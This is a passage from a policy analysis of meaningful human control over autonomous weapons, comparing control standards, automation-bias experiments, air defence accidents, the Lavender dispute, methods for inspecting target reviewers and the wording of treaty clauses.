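Having chosen the attack, the drafter still has to say what makes control over it sufficient. Article 36's 2016 paper proposes four elements.

**Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** A predictable weapon responds to a situation as its users expect. A reliable one seldom fails, and fails harmlessly when it does. A transparent one is understandable to the soldiers who use it, whom Roff and Moyes contrast with "an ideal user in a lab". A well-known and possibly apocryphal story about a neural network shows why transparency matters. The network seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones very accurately, until somebody noticed that it was sorting the photographs by whether the sky was cloudy.

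Even a user who understands a weapon perfectly does not control it if she does not know where she is sending it. Article 36 wants users to have accurate information about the outcome they are seeking, what they must avoid, how the weapon works, and what is in the area. Knowing how the weapon works includes knowing what else might match the target profile and how far the blast will reach.

According to the Modern War Institute, Article 36's original 2013 version of this element required information on why any specific object had been suggested as a target. Taken literally, that excludes the lorry munition, because no specific lorry has been suggested as a target at launch. The 2016 version refers instead to the types of object that a weapon will identify as targets. A user can meet this requirement by understanding the target profile, so the group had allowed for some autonomous weapons, perhaps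 unintentionally.

**Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.** Information goes out of date, so a person must activate the weapon while what she knows is still true. Article 36 says that a weapon that operates for longer may also need somebody who can stop it. Roff and Moyes said that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. They also allowed the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", so a clause that copied their wording would let one machine supervise another.

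**Accountability to a certain standard** works before an attack as well as after it, because people take more care when they expect to face consequences. Article 36 applies it to the commander and to those who make the weapon or supply the information. But accountability doesn't give anyone more control over an attack in progress, and if the other elements are missing, it may only identify someone to punish. Roff compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who trains or looks after an animal badly has neglected a duty, even though nobody steers the animal.

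The elements are cumulative, and Article 36 says each needs its own test of sufficiency, but it supplies none. A drafter can use the list to decide which questions to ask about a weapon, but two governments could ask them all and reach opposite answers.

### Where other standards disagree

Horowitz and Scharre, who worked at an American defence think tank, set their standard by looking at the weapons that soldiers already use. They require that:

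- people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- those people know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre were responding to a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 had called for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. They objected that nobody has had full awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a catapult's stone cannot be recalled after launch. By their standard, a commander can control a missile she cannot recall if she understands how it will behave.

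This keeps the standard realistic, but it also assumes present practice is good enough. Roff and Moyes left open how far present practice should shape expectations for the future, since control over existing weapons has limits. Horowitz and Scharre did not decide whether control has to apply to each attack or could apply to the rules of engagement for a whole operation. Until someone settles that, the general with forty munitions can claim to meet their conditions.

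In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, *tracking* and *tracing*. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Suppose the commander would never want to hit a lorry full of wounded men. If the munition cannot tell such a lorry from one full of shells, it does not track her reasons, however carefully she chose the road. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand properly what it can do and to accept their own moral responsibility for it.

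Neither condition requires that anyone be able to intervene. A very discriminating machine could therefore be under meaningful control with nobody watching it, while a simple weapon in the hands of an ignorant soldier might not be. This standard is the most permissive toward advanced autonomy. It is also the hardest to verify, because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop button more easily than whether it responds to the right reasons. The reasons may also conflict, as when a government wants as few civilian deaths as possible and a battalion under fire wants the nearest gun destroyed.

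Amoroso and Tamburrini instead identify three tasks for the human. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents malfunctions from harming civilians. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would easily notice. As an "accountability attractor", the person is involved enough for a court to convict them if the attack is a crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, including the lives of enemy soldiers.

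Under a test borrowed from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. To claim this kind of control, she must be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it. That confidence should fall as hours pass and civilians, vehicles and enemy radars move. Susanne Burri thinks a conscientious commander can avoid the problem by using the weapon only where she can tell that the harm will be permissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she may be unable to tell in a crowded, fast-changing fight.

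They conclude that no single level of control suits every weapon. By default, they would require a high level of human control over selecting and attacking targets, and would allow less only for particular weapons and uses that states had agreed on. Germany's MANTIS and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells, are plausible candidates for less control. The Israeli Harpy NG, which can hunt for radars for up to nine hours, is a poor candidate because an enemy may park a mobile radar beside a hospital after launch. This rule has the practical advantage of covering cases where governments disagree, since the stricter standard then continues to apply.

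Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to reconcile the competing lists. He collected statements about meaningful human control from states, organisations and scholars between 2013 and 2021, gave them all equal weight, and found five recurring elements. He arranged them in the order in which the person deploying a weapon would meet them:

- *Awareness* means understanding the weapon, its surroundings and how each will affect the other, including what the enemy may do to mislead it.
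- *Weaponeering* is the choice of weapon, and includes the choice not to use this one.
- *Context control* means narrowing the task, for instance by ruling out some targets, switching off the software's ability to learn in the field, fencing off an area, setting a time limit or keeping a live link.
- *Prediction* depends on the earlier steps, because only someone who knows the weapon and has limited its task can foresee what it will do.
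- *Accountability* then rests on what the person knew and decided.

The order is Kwik's most useful contribution. A commander who cannot foresee the result can go back and shorten the search, or choose another weapon if that is not enough. His method is less helpful where the sources really disagree. Many authors mention the power to abort, but that does not settle whether a weapon without it is acceptable.

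Applying the standards to three weapons shows how they differ. None of these authors judged these cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their criteria. The first weapon is a sensor-fused round fired at a column in empty desert that the commander has watched all morning. The second is the lorry munition, which searches for six hours with no communications link. The third is an imaginary machine that is superb at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. An expert commander launches it, and it roams a province for a week.

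| Standard | Round over watched desert | Lorry munition without a link | Superb machine in a province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Acceptable | Probably not: her information goes out of date and nobody can intervene | No: it moves from one attack to another |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | No: nobody can abort the attack | No | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Acceptable | Acceptable if she knows enough about the road to ensure lawfulness | Undecided: they leave the level of control open |
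| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Acceptable | No, if it cannot respond to facts that matter to her | Possibly acceptable |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Only if states have agreed to an exception | No, unless states agree to one | No |
| Kwik | Acceptable | Only if she can predict six hours ahead | Probably not: she cannot foresee a week of attacks |

Pressing a button whenever a light comes on is not meaningful control under any of them, so that case cannot help anyone choose between them. The lorry munition is a better test, and much of the disagreement about it concerns how far ahead a commander can foresee events.

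### Area and time in numbers

Article 36 argued that in any given environment, a larger area and a longer search make a weapon's effects less predictable and so reduce human control.

Suppose a commander launches a munition to search for army lorries in countryside that has 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre at launch. Each hour, one more civilian vehicle arrives per square kilometre, and 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 wrongly matches the target profile. If the munition searches 2 square kilometres for half an hour, it encounters 2 × (2 + 0.5) = 5 civilian vehicles, with 0.005 expected false matches. If it searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, it encounters 100 × (2 + 6) = 800 civilian vehicles, with 0.8 expected false matches, or 160 times as many.

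| Area | Search time | Civilian vehicles there at launch | Arriving later | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sq km | 30 minutes | 4 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 2 sq km | 6 hours | 4 | 12 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 100 sq km | 30 minutes | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 100 sq km | 6 hours | 200 | 600 | 0.8 | 55% |

Area and time affect the commander's control differently. Enlarging the area multiplies the number of vehicles, but with good surveillance she could in principle still know about most of them. Lengthening the search increases the share of vehicles that arrive after she decides, from one in five in both half-hour searches to three in four in both six-hour searches. She could not identify these vehicles at launch, however careful she was, and a limit on area alone would not address this problem.

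The calculation assumes that vehicles are spread evenly, that the munition inspects each one once and keeps searching for the whole period, and that mistakes are independent. A munition with a single warhead would stop at its first match, which might be a real army lorry, so it would hit fewer civilians than calculated. Mistakes may also cluster. If the profile matches one make of lorry and a bakery owns a dozen of them, the munition may make no mistakes for weeks and then several in one morning.

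The error rate is the least reliable assumption. If testers measured 1 in 1,000 in clear weather, and smoke or enemy decoys raise it to 1 in 100, the expected number of false matches in the longest and widest search rises from 0.8 to eight. The calculation also leaves out who is in each vehicle, who is standing beside a lorry that the munition identifies correctly, and whether destroying a lorry is still useful after six hours, so it cannot show that a search is lawful. An expected 0.8 false matches might be excessive to destroy one load of ammunition, but not to stop lorries supplying an assault on a city. Using another weapon might also do more harm.

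Dividing a large search into small ones makes it safer only if the commander examines each area before launching. Fifty searches of 2 square kilometres, each lasting half an hour, produce 50 × 0.005, or 0.25 expected false matches, the same as one half-hour search of 100 square kilometres. Suppose that half of the civilian vehicles are in ten of the fifty areas, around a market town. If the commander looks at each area and leaves those ten out, she halves the expected number of false matches. If she approves all fifty with one signature, the expected number is still 0.25, despite the limit on the size of each attack.

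## Checking whether control is real in use

A commander who approves fifty search areas without looking at them has only *nominal* control, meaning that the procedure includes human approval but the approval has little or no effect on what the weapons attack. An inspector cannot tell this from her signature and has to look for other evidence.

### How approval loses its effect

Control can become nominal without anyone intending it. Suppose an officer reviews 30 proposed targets a day and spends 20 minutes on each, which takes ten hours. The army then buys software that proposes 300 a day, without adding reviewers. The officer now has two minutes per target, so she stops telephoning the unit that last saw the building, and later stops comparing old photographs with new ones. She can still refuse any target, but she can no longer reliably tell which ones she should refuse.

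Extra time would not help an operator if the screen showed only a map reference and a confidence score, because neither would give her grounds for disagreeing with the score. She would need the evidence behind it, such as the video or the intercepted call.

Even with time and evidence, the officer may defer to the software because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. She makes an error of commission if she approves a strike on a school that the software labels as a barracks, and an error of omission if she overlooks a school beside a real barracks because the software raised no alert. Better software can make her less careful, because after 200 sound proposals she has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of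 these errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### Air defence before 2025

Air defence crews have supervised fast, partly automated weapons for decades. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, which an established practice of relying on the automated settings made more likely. A more sceptical operator might have helped, but the organisation was responsible for that practice.

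Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined four systems involved in fatal failures, including the Patriot. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. An operator may have little to do for months, then have seconds to understand a complicated situation and correct the machine. Bode and Watts call this control meaningless because nobody can deliberate at that speed. They also think each new automated function has lowered expectations of what operators should do, and that this pattern could undermine any standard diplomats agree on.

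Two of their cases show how little time or information a crew may have. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with a Tor-M1 system, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier, and its air defences were on high alert. The Tor can reportedly launch a missile eight seconds after identifying a target. In July 2014, a crew shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine with a Buk launcher, killing 298 people. This crew probably lacked information, because the launcher seems to have operated without the command vehicle and large radar that normally accompany it. According to one expert, such a crew would know only that something was flying at 33,000 feet.

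People can also err by trusting themselves too much. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. Bode and Watts, citing the Pentagon's investigation, report that AEGIS could not determine aircraft types and that the crew misread some of what it displayed. On either account, the crew could have held their fire, but having that power did not ensure sound judgement.

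These cases cannot show how often supervision fails, because Bode and Watts selected them for having ended in disaster. It is also uncertain how much the Buk's crew controlled the launch. But the cases do support Bode and Watts's view that real control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know the situation around the target, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's choice and abort the attack. They consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea". The crew of an isolated Buk launcher, for example, could hardly have known the situation around the target, however well trained they were.

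### Schwarz on the operator's moral agency

Elke Schwarz, who co-wrote the history of cold violence with Neil Renic, doubts that operators can remain fully capable of moral decisions inside such systems. In her 2021 paper *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she objected to treating a weapon with AI as a tool that simply carries out its user's wishes. The interface also influences what the user notices and which options she considers.

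Schwarz draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza for an account of what it takes to act as a moral agent. The operator must see herself as responsible, know enough to foresee the likely results, and reach the decision by a process that is her own. Schwarz thinks that AI-enabled weapons interfere with this in three ways:

- People have a quick, automatic way of reasoning and a slower, deliberate one. Working with computers encourages the quick one, which smooths over doubt and ignores missing evidence. Operators also come to treat the machine as the expert.
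- The operator cannot see how the software reached its recommendation. If a commander gave orders that put dark-skinned people at greater risk, she might know enough about his prejudices to challenge him. If the software had learned a similar bias from its data, she might never notice.
- The system works far faster than she can think, and its predictions press her to act before an opportunity passes.

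Schwarz fears that people who leave hard moral decisions to machines will become worse at making them over time. She still considers meaningful human control a useful legal safeguard, but doubts that it can ensure morally adequate decisions in these systems.

Armies can try to address operators' cognitive limits through training and better interfaces. Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Schwarz concedes that training and long experience might overcome these limits, but argues that engineers update the software so often that an operator may never form a reliable picture of how it behaves. An army could test this by measuring how well operators catch errors before and after an update. Testing her claim that moral skills decay would take years, and the experiments so far have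 lasted minutes.

### Experiments on a machine's advice

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

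| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on whether to kill reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, participants' identifications were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them, even though it had told them it could make mistakes. A humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

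But participants could not check the robot's opinion, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less confident initially. Relying on a partner who seems competent is reasonable when memory is failing, even though this partner was useless. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should test people with relevant expertise.

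Horowitz and Kahn used a task that people could usually check. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, attributed to an AI or a human analyst. They changed their first answer 23% of the time.

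Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practicing, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

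In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

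This is the best evidence here for the reply to Schwarz, but it does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, had studied more science and engineering, and took the test three years later than the public. They were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52%, although the difference remained after adjustment. The experiment did not put them under fire and could not measure errors of omission. Cadets were also no better than the public at using good advice, failing to switch in response to correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%, though some of them may have been confident in their first answer.

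The contrast with Holbrook's results suggests that people defer less when they can check the machine's output. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the wings and tail with a guide. This is probably not the whole explanation, because people in the nine-country survey switched after AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft.

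Watching what operators do is a better test of control than asking whether they trust the machine. In a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethics, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often questioned the machine's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. People may be quicker to doubt a computer's moral advice than what it detects, or they may not notice how much it influences them.

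Interfaces might also help if they make people deliberate before seeing the machine's recommendation, or show it only when asked, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but they may not work as well for an exhausted officer with 300 targets to review.

### The dispute over Lavender

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes, but the officers' account suggests that the approval was almost a formality.

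Longreads (2024) quotes the central claims. Early in the war, officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. They did this despite knowing that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

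Nover repeats The Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets in *Israel's lethal AI*. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take about 206 hours, roughly a working week for five people. If the 10% error rate applied throughout, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking that the target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who merely knew a militant. These totals are illustrative, because the reports do not establish that staff reviewed everyone or that the error rate was constant.

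The army rejected this account, replying that its analysts must examine targets independently, according to The Conversation, though Nover notes that it did not deny Lavender existed. Fortune (2024) could not verify the sources' claims. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, because in both, software gathered the data and did the initial analysis. They differ on how much people checked afterwards. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that analysts under pressure followed it.

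Citing a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, Kahn and colleagues write that the famous early claim about operators having only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. If so, automation bias was not the main problem. A commander who accepts a lower confidence score gets more targets and more mistakes, and even a conscientious analyst who applies that threshold will approve many of those mistakes. The commander would have had real control over how many errors to tolerate, but the analyst would have had little control over any particular strike.

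The public evidence is not enough to show which account is right. The army could make its case much stronger by publishing how long reviews took and how many of Lavender's proposals its analysts rejected.

### Targeting software and drones in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent reports concern software that helps people find targets. In the 2026 American war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of one such program, the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report, write that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before 2026, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people, where the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000.

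Those figures measure how quickly the work can now move, but not how much a commander's approval mattered. Little judgement was lost with the 2,000 people if most of them had copied coordinates between computers, but a great deal may have been if many had checked targets. The same question about human judgement applies to Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems, which also combine battlefield data and offer recommendations.

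Much less is certain about drones that might choose targets themselves. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that forces usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, but that the munitions appear able to attack without it. In 2025, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* described weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. That description is so strict that it excludes even a drone that picks its own lorry within an area chosen by a commander. A June 2025 survey of Russian and Ukrainian drone projects by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, is titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, but it may already be out of date.

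None of these works establishes how often drones in Ukraine or elsewhere select a target without human approval. Video of a strike seldom shows whether a person chose the target. If a drone's camera shows it diving into a lorry, a pilot may have steered it all the way, or she may have chosen the lorry and let software finish the dive after jamming cut the link. But the drone may also have found the lorry by itself, and only its internal records or honest testimony from its crew would reveal which of these happened.

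Manufacturers may exaggerate how autonomous their drones are, and armies have reasons to keep this secret. A claim that a drone *can* attack without approval is therefore weak evidence that it has done so. An official assurance that a human is always involved is also weak evidence of real control, because the human's role may be nominal.

### A test with 1,000 proposed targets

If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are unlawful, a careful reviewer might reject 60 of those 100 and approve 40, while a deferential reviewer might reject 10 and approve 90. A human approves every strike in both cases, but the careful reviewer prevents six times as many unlawful attacks.

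Counting how many targets each reviewer rejects can mislead. Suppose the careful reviewer also rejects 30 sound targets by mistake and the deferential one rejects 5. A third reviewer rejects one target in ten at random, without ever looking at the evidence.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Sound targets rejected | Total rejected | Wrong strikes approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
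|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Careful | 60 | 30 | 90 | 40 | 4.4% |
| Deferential | 10 | 5 | 15 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Random | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 10.0% |

The random reviewer rejects the most targets but leaves the proportion of wrong strikes unchanged. An army that wanted to look conscientious could easily produce a high rejection rate this way. A careful reviewer may also have a low rejection rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject 1%. The useful measure is the share of wrong targets that a reviewer catches, together with the share of sound targets she rejects.

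In war, nobody has a list of wrong targets against which to check a reviewer's decisions. An inspector could ask a separate team to re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected proposals, with more time and without seeing the earlier decisions. The team would make mistakes too, especially if it relied on the same faulty intelligence. Investigations after strikes can add evidence, but they reveal little about targets that the reviewer rejected.

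An exercise can supply the missing answers if the inspector mixes known errors into a realistic list of proposals and counts how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be about 40% to 80%. That distinguishes her from someone who catches 2, but not from someone who would catch 45% in the long run. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. The exercise should match the pace and fatigue of real operations, and nobody should plant false targets in a live system without a reliable barrier against attacking them.

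No person sees a list of an autonomous weapon system's targets, so the inspector can test the decision to launch instead. In an exercise, some proposed launches might rely on an old map, allow too long a search, or cover a road that refugees have begun to use. A commander with real control would notice many of these problems and refuse the launch or narrow the search. If the commander approves every launch, her authority over the weapon is probably nominal.

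### What an inspector needs to see

Test results show how reviewers perform in an exercise. To judge whether they work in the same way during a war, an inspector would need access to the following:

- Rejection rates for each type of target, with the reasons for each refusal and the results of any later re-examination. A sudden fall after a software update or an increase in proposals deserves investigation.
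- The time spent on each decision, including the shortest times and those at the end of long shifts. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 decisions take about five and a half hours, while at ten minutes each they take 167 hours. Twenty seconds might be enough to recognise a bus on clear video, but not to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group.
- The information on the reviewer's screen at the moment she decided. The inspector should check whether she could see the underlying evidence, its age, the civilians nearby and the system's known weaknesses, or only a label and a score.
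- Evidence that she had the power to refuse. This includes the orders she worked under, any quota, what happened to people who refused often, and how many refusals a superior overruled. It also matters whether the system holds fire or attacks if she does nothing.

Another particularly useful record would be each reviewer's judgement before the software gives its advice. The aircraft experiments recorded this, and an army could do the same whenever there is time. The inspector would then know how often reviewers changed their minds to agree with the software, and could re-examine a sample to see how often they were right to do so. Recording a judgement first might also reduce automation bias, because reviewers would have to think before they saw the advice.

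The orders matter because even good reviewers may be working under bad ones. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not with the operator's psychology. An inspector who tested only the operator would miss this fault.

Some of these records would reveal how an army fights, so few governments will give them to foreign inspectors. Governments could still require their own forces to keep the records and let cleared national inspectors see them. Article 36 argued that a weapon's supporters should have to demonstrate meaningful human control, which a government would struggle to do without these records.

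## Choosing the words and legal form of a treaty clause

Few governments will keep detailed records of how their commanders approve attacks unless a rule requires them to. Whoever drafts that rule has to choose an adjective, a noun, the phrase's legal role and its level of precision. Diplomats have argued most about the adjective, which is probably the least important of these choices.

### The adjective

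Critics of "meaningful" call it vague. Article 36 replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are just as vague until somebody sets out what the control consists of. That is true of a one-line clause. But when two governments disagree about a weapon, each adjective favours different arguments:

- "Meaningful" gives lawyers an argument against the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. It leaves open how much more than that a commander must do.
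- "Appropriate" lets the requirement vary, so a ship's crew with seconds to react may do less than a staff planning to bomb a bridge. In practice, the government that owns the weapon decides what is appropriate.
- "Context-appropriate", the adjective in the Geneva draft, helps an objector slightly more, because she can argue that a crowded town calls for more control than the open sea. A general can equally argue that urgency is part of the context.
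- "Effective" directs attention to results. If a munition hits only army lorries, its user can claim effective control even if nobody thought about the drivers.
- "Sufficient" sets a minimum, but only if the clause adds what the control must be sufficient for.

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) suggests that the Geneva talks dropped the term "meaningful human control" because some states had come to see it as too political, not because they rejected the idea behind it.

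The United States has used "appropriate" since 2012. Its current policy, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that this revision repeated the 2012 wording and missed a chance to clear up its ambiguity. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, there are three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

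### Control, judgement or involvement

"Involvement" is the weakest noun, since even an operator who presses the button without thinking is involved. "Judgement" requires thought, but an officer may correctly judge that a lorry is full of wounded men and have no means of calling off the munition. "Control" suggests that the operator can stop an attack, but not necessarily that they are thinking about it, because someone with a working stop button might never look at the screen.

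Human Rights Watch argues that "control" covers both the reasoning and the action that carries it out, and that the word is familiar in international law. Commanders can be criminally liable for subordinates under their "effective command and control", and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to "prevent, reduce and control pollution". These precedents show that governments can accept the word, but they do not support the campaigners' strict reading of it. A state can control pollution through permits and inspections, without anyone approving each discharge. Roff, who takes control of weapons to mean rules and procedures, could cite the same precedent. A drafter who wants to cover both reasoning and the power to act on it should therefore write "judgement and control", as the Geneva draft does.

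The verb in a clause matters as much as the noun. Under Directive 3000.09, engineers must design weapons "to allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgement. A weapon could meet this requirement even if every commander who used it approved attacks without thinking. A separate provision requires users to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but it does not mention levels of judgement.

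The US Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a stronger verb in its draft defence bill for 2027, finished in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate levels of human judgement. This duty would concern what people do, and no one could remove it without Congress's agreement, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described another update to the directive as still pending in July 2026.

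### Definition, prohibition or duty

A treaty can define the autonomous weapons it covers as those that lack human control, as the advocacy group Article 36 proposed. This avoids a long argument about how intelligent a machine must be to count as autonomous.

The Mine Ban Treaty draws a similar line. Human Rights Watch explains that it bans anti-personnel mines set off by the victim but not those a soldier detonates by remote control. An inspector can check which kind of trigger a mine has, but she can't tell from a munition's hardware what its commander knew about the road. If control is part of the definition, a government that claims to control its munition is also claiming that the munition is exempt from the treaty, including any duties to test it and keep records.

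The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) avoids this problem. It would cover every weapon that determines its target by processing sensor data, whether or not a human controls it, and then impose three kinds of obligation:

- States would have a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.
- They could not develop, produce or use systems that by their nature lack such control, for example because machine learning has made them too complex for their users to understand. The ban could also extend to all systems that target people, even those under meaningful control.
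- For all other systems, states would have positive duties to ensure control in use. A treaty might require operators to understand a weapon before activating it, or limit where and for how long it may operate.

Human Rights Watch, which helped write this proposal, compares it to Additional Protocol I. Article 48 states the general rule of distinction, Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take.

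Prohibitions and duties suit different weapons. A prohibition is easier to monitor and can stigmatise a weapon even among governments that never join the treaty. But it works poorly for a weapon like the sensor-fused round, which is acceptable over empty desert but not over a village. A duty can deal with such cases because it applies to each use, although violations are harder to detect.

The campaign also chose "use of force" instead of "attack". "Use of force" covers police as well as soldiers, and earlier stages of targeting as well as the strike. "Attack" fits the existing law of war better, but a drafter who uses it will need a separate rule for the police.

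The ICRC would regulate autonomous weapons without making human control the legal test. In May 2021, it recommended prohibiting those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against persons. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. These limits are partly meant to ensure human control. In a later submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC wrote that the need for control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty even if the text does not explicitly require it.

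This approach avoids an argument about "meaningful", but negotiators may have the same argument about another word. Scharre predicted in Defense One (2021) that if the ICRC's recommendations caught on, debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon. The ICRC was still calling for both prohibitions and restrictions in 2026. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has made less progress. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) objects that states have not dealt with these weapons in the Geneva text, and warns that a narrow focus on legal compliance could make human control a secondary concern.

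Governments have offered drafts of their own. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists 14 sponsors, nine of them Latin American, for a 2022 draft Protocol VI. The draft would add a new protocol to the CCW, like the one that bans blinding lasers.

The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom responded with *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and resubmitted them in 2024 with Estonia among the additional sponsors. The title describes the articles as "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law" (IHL). Military powers can accept rules based on IHL more easily because they already have to obey it. But such rules do little to address objections that go beyond IHL. The munition that killed the lorry driver attacked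 a lawful target and harmed no civilians, so a prohibition that only restated existing law would not have stopped it.

### An open standard or fixed limits

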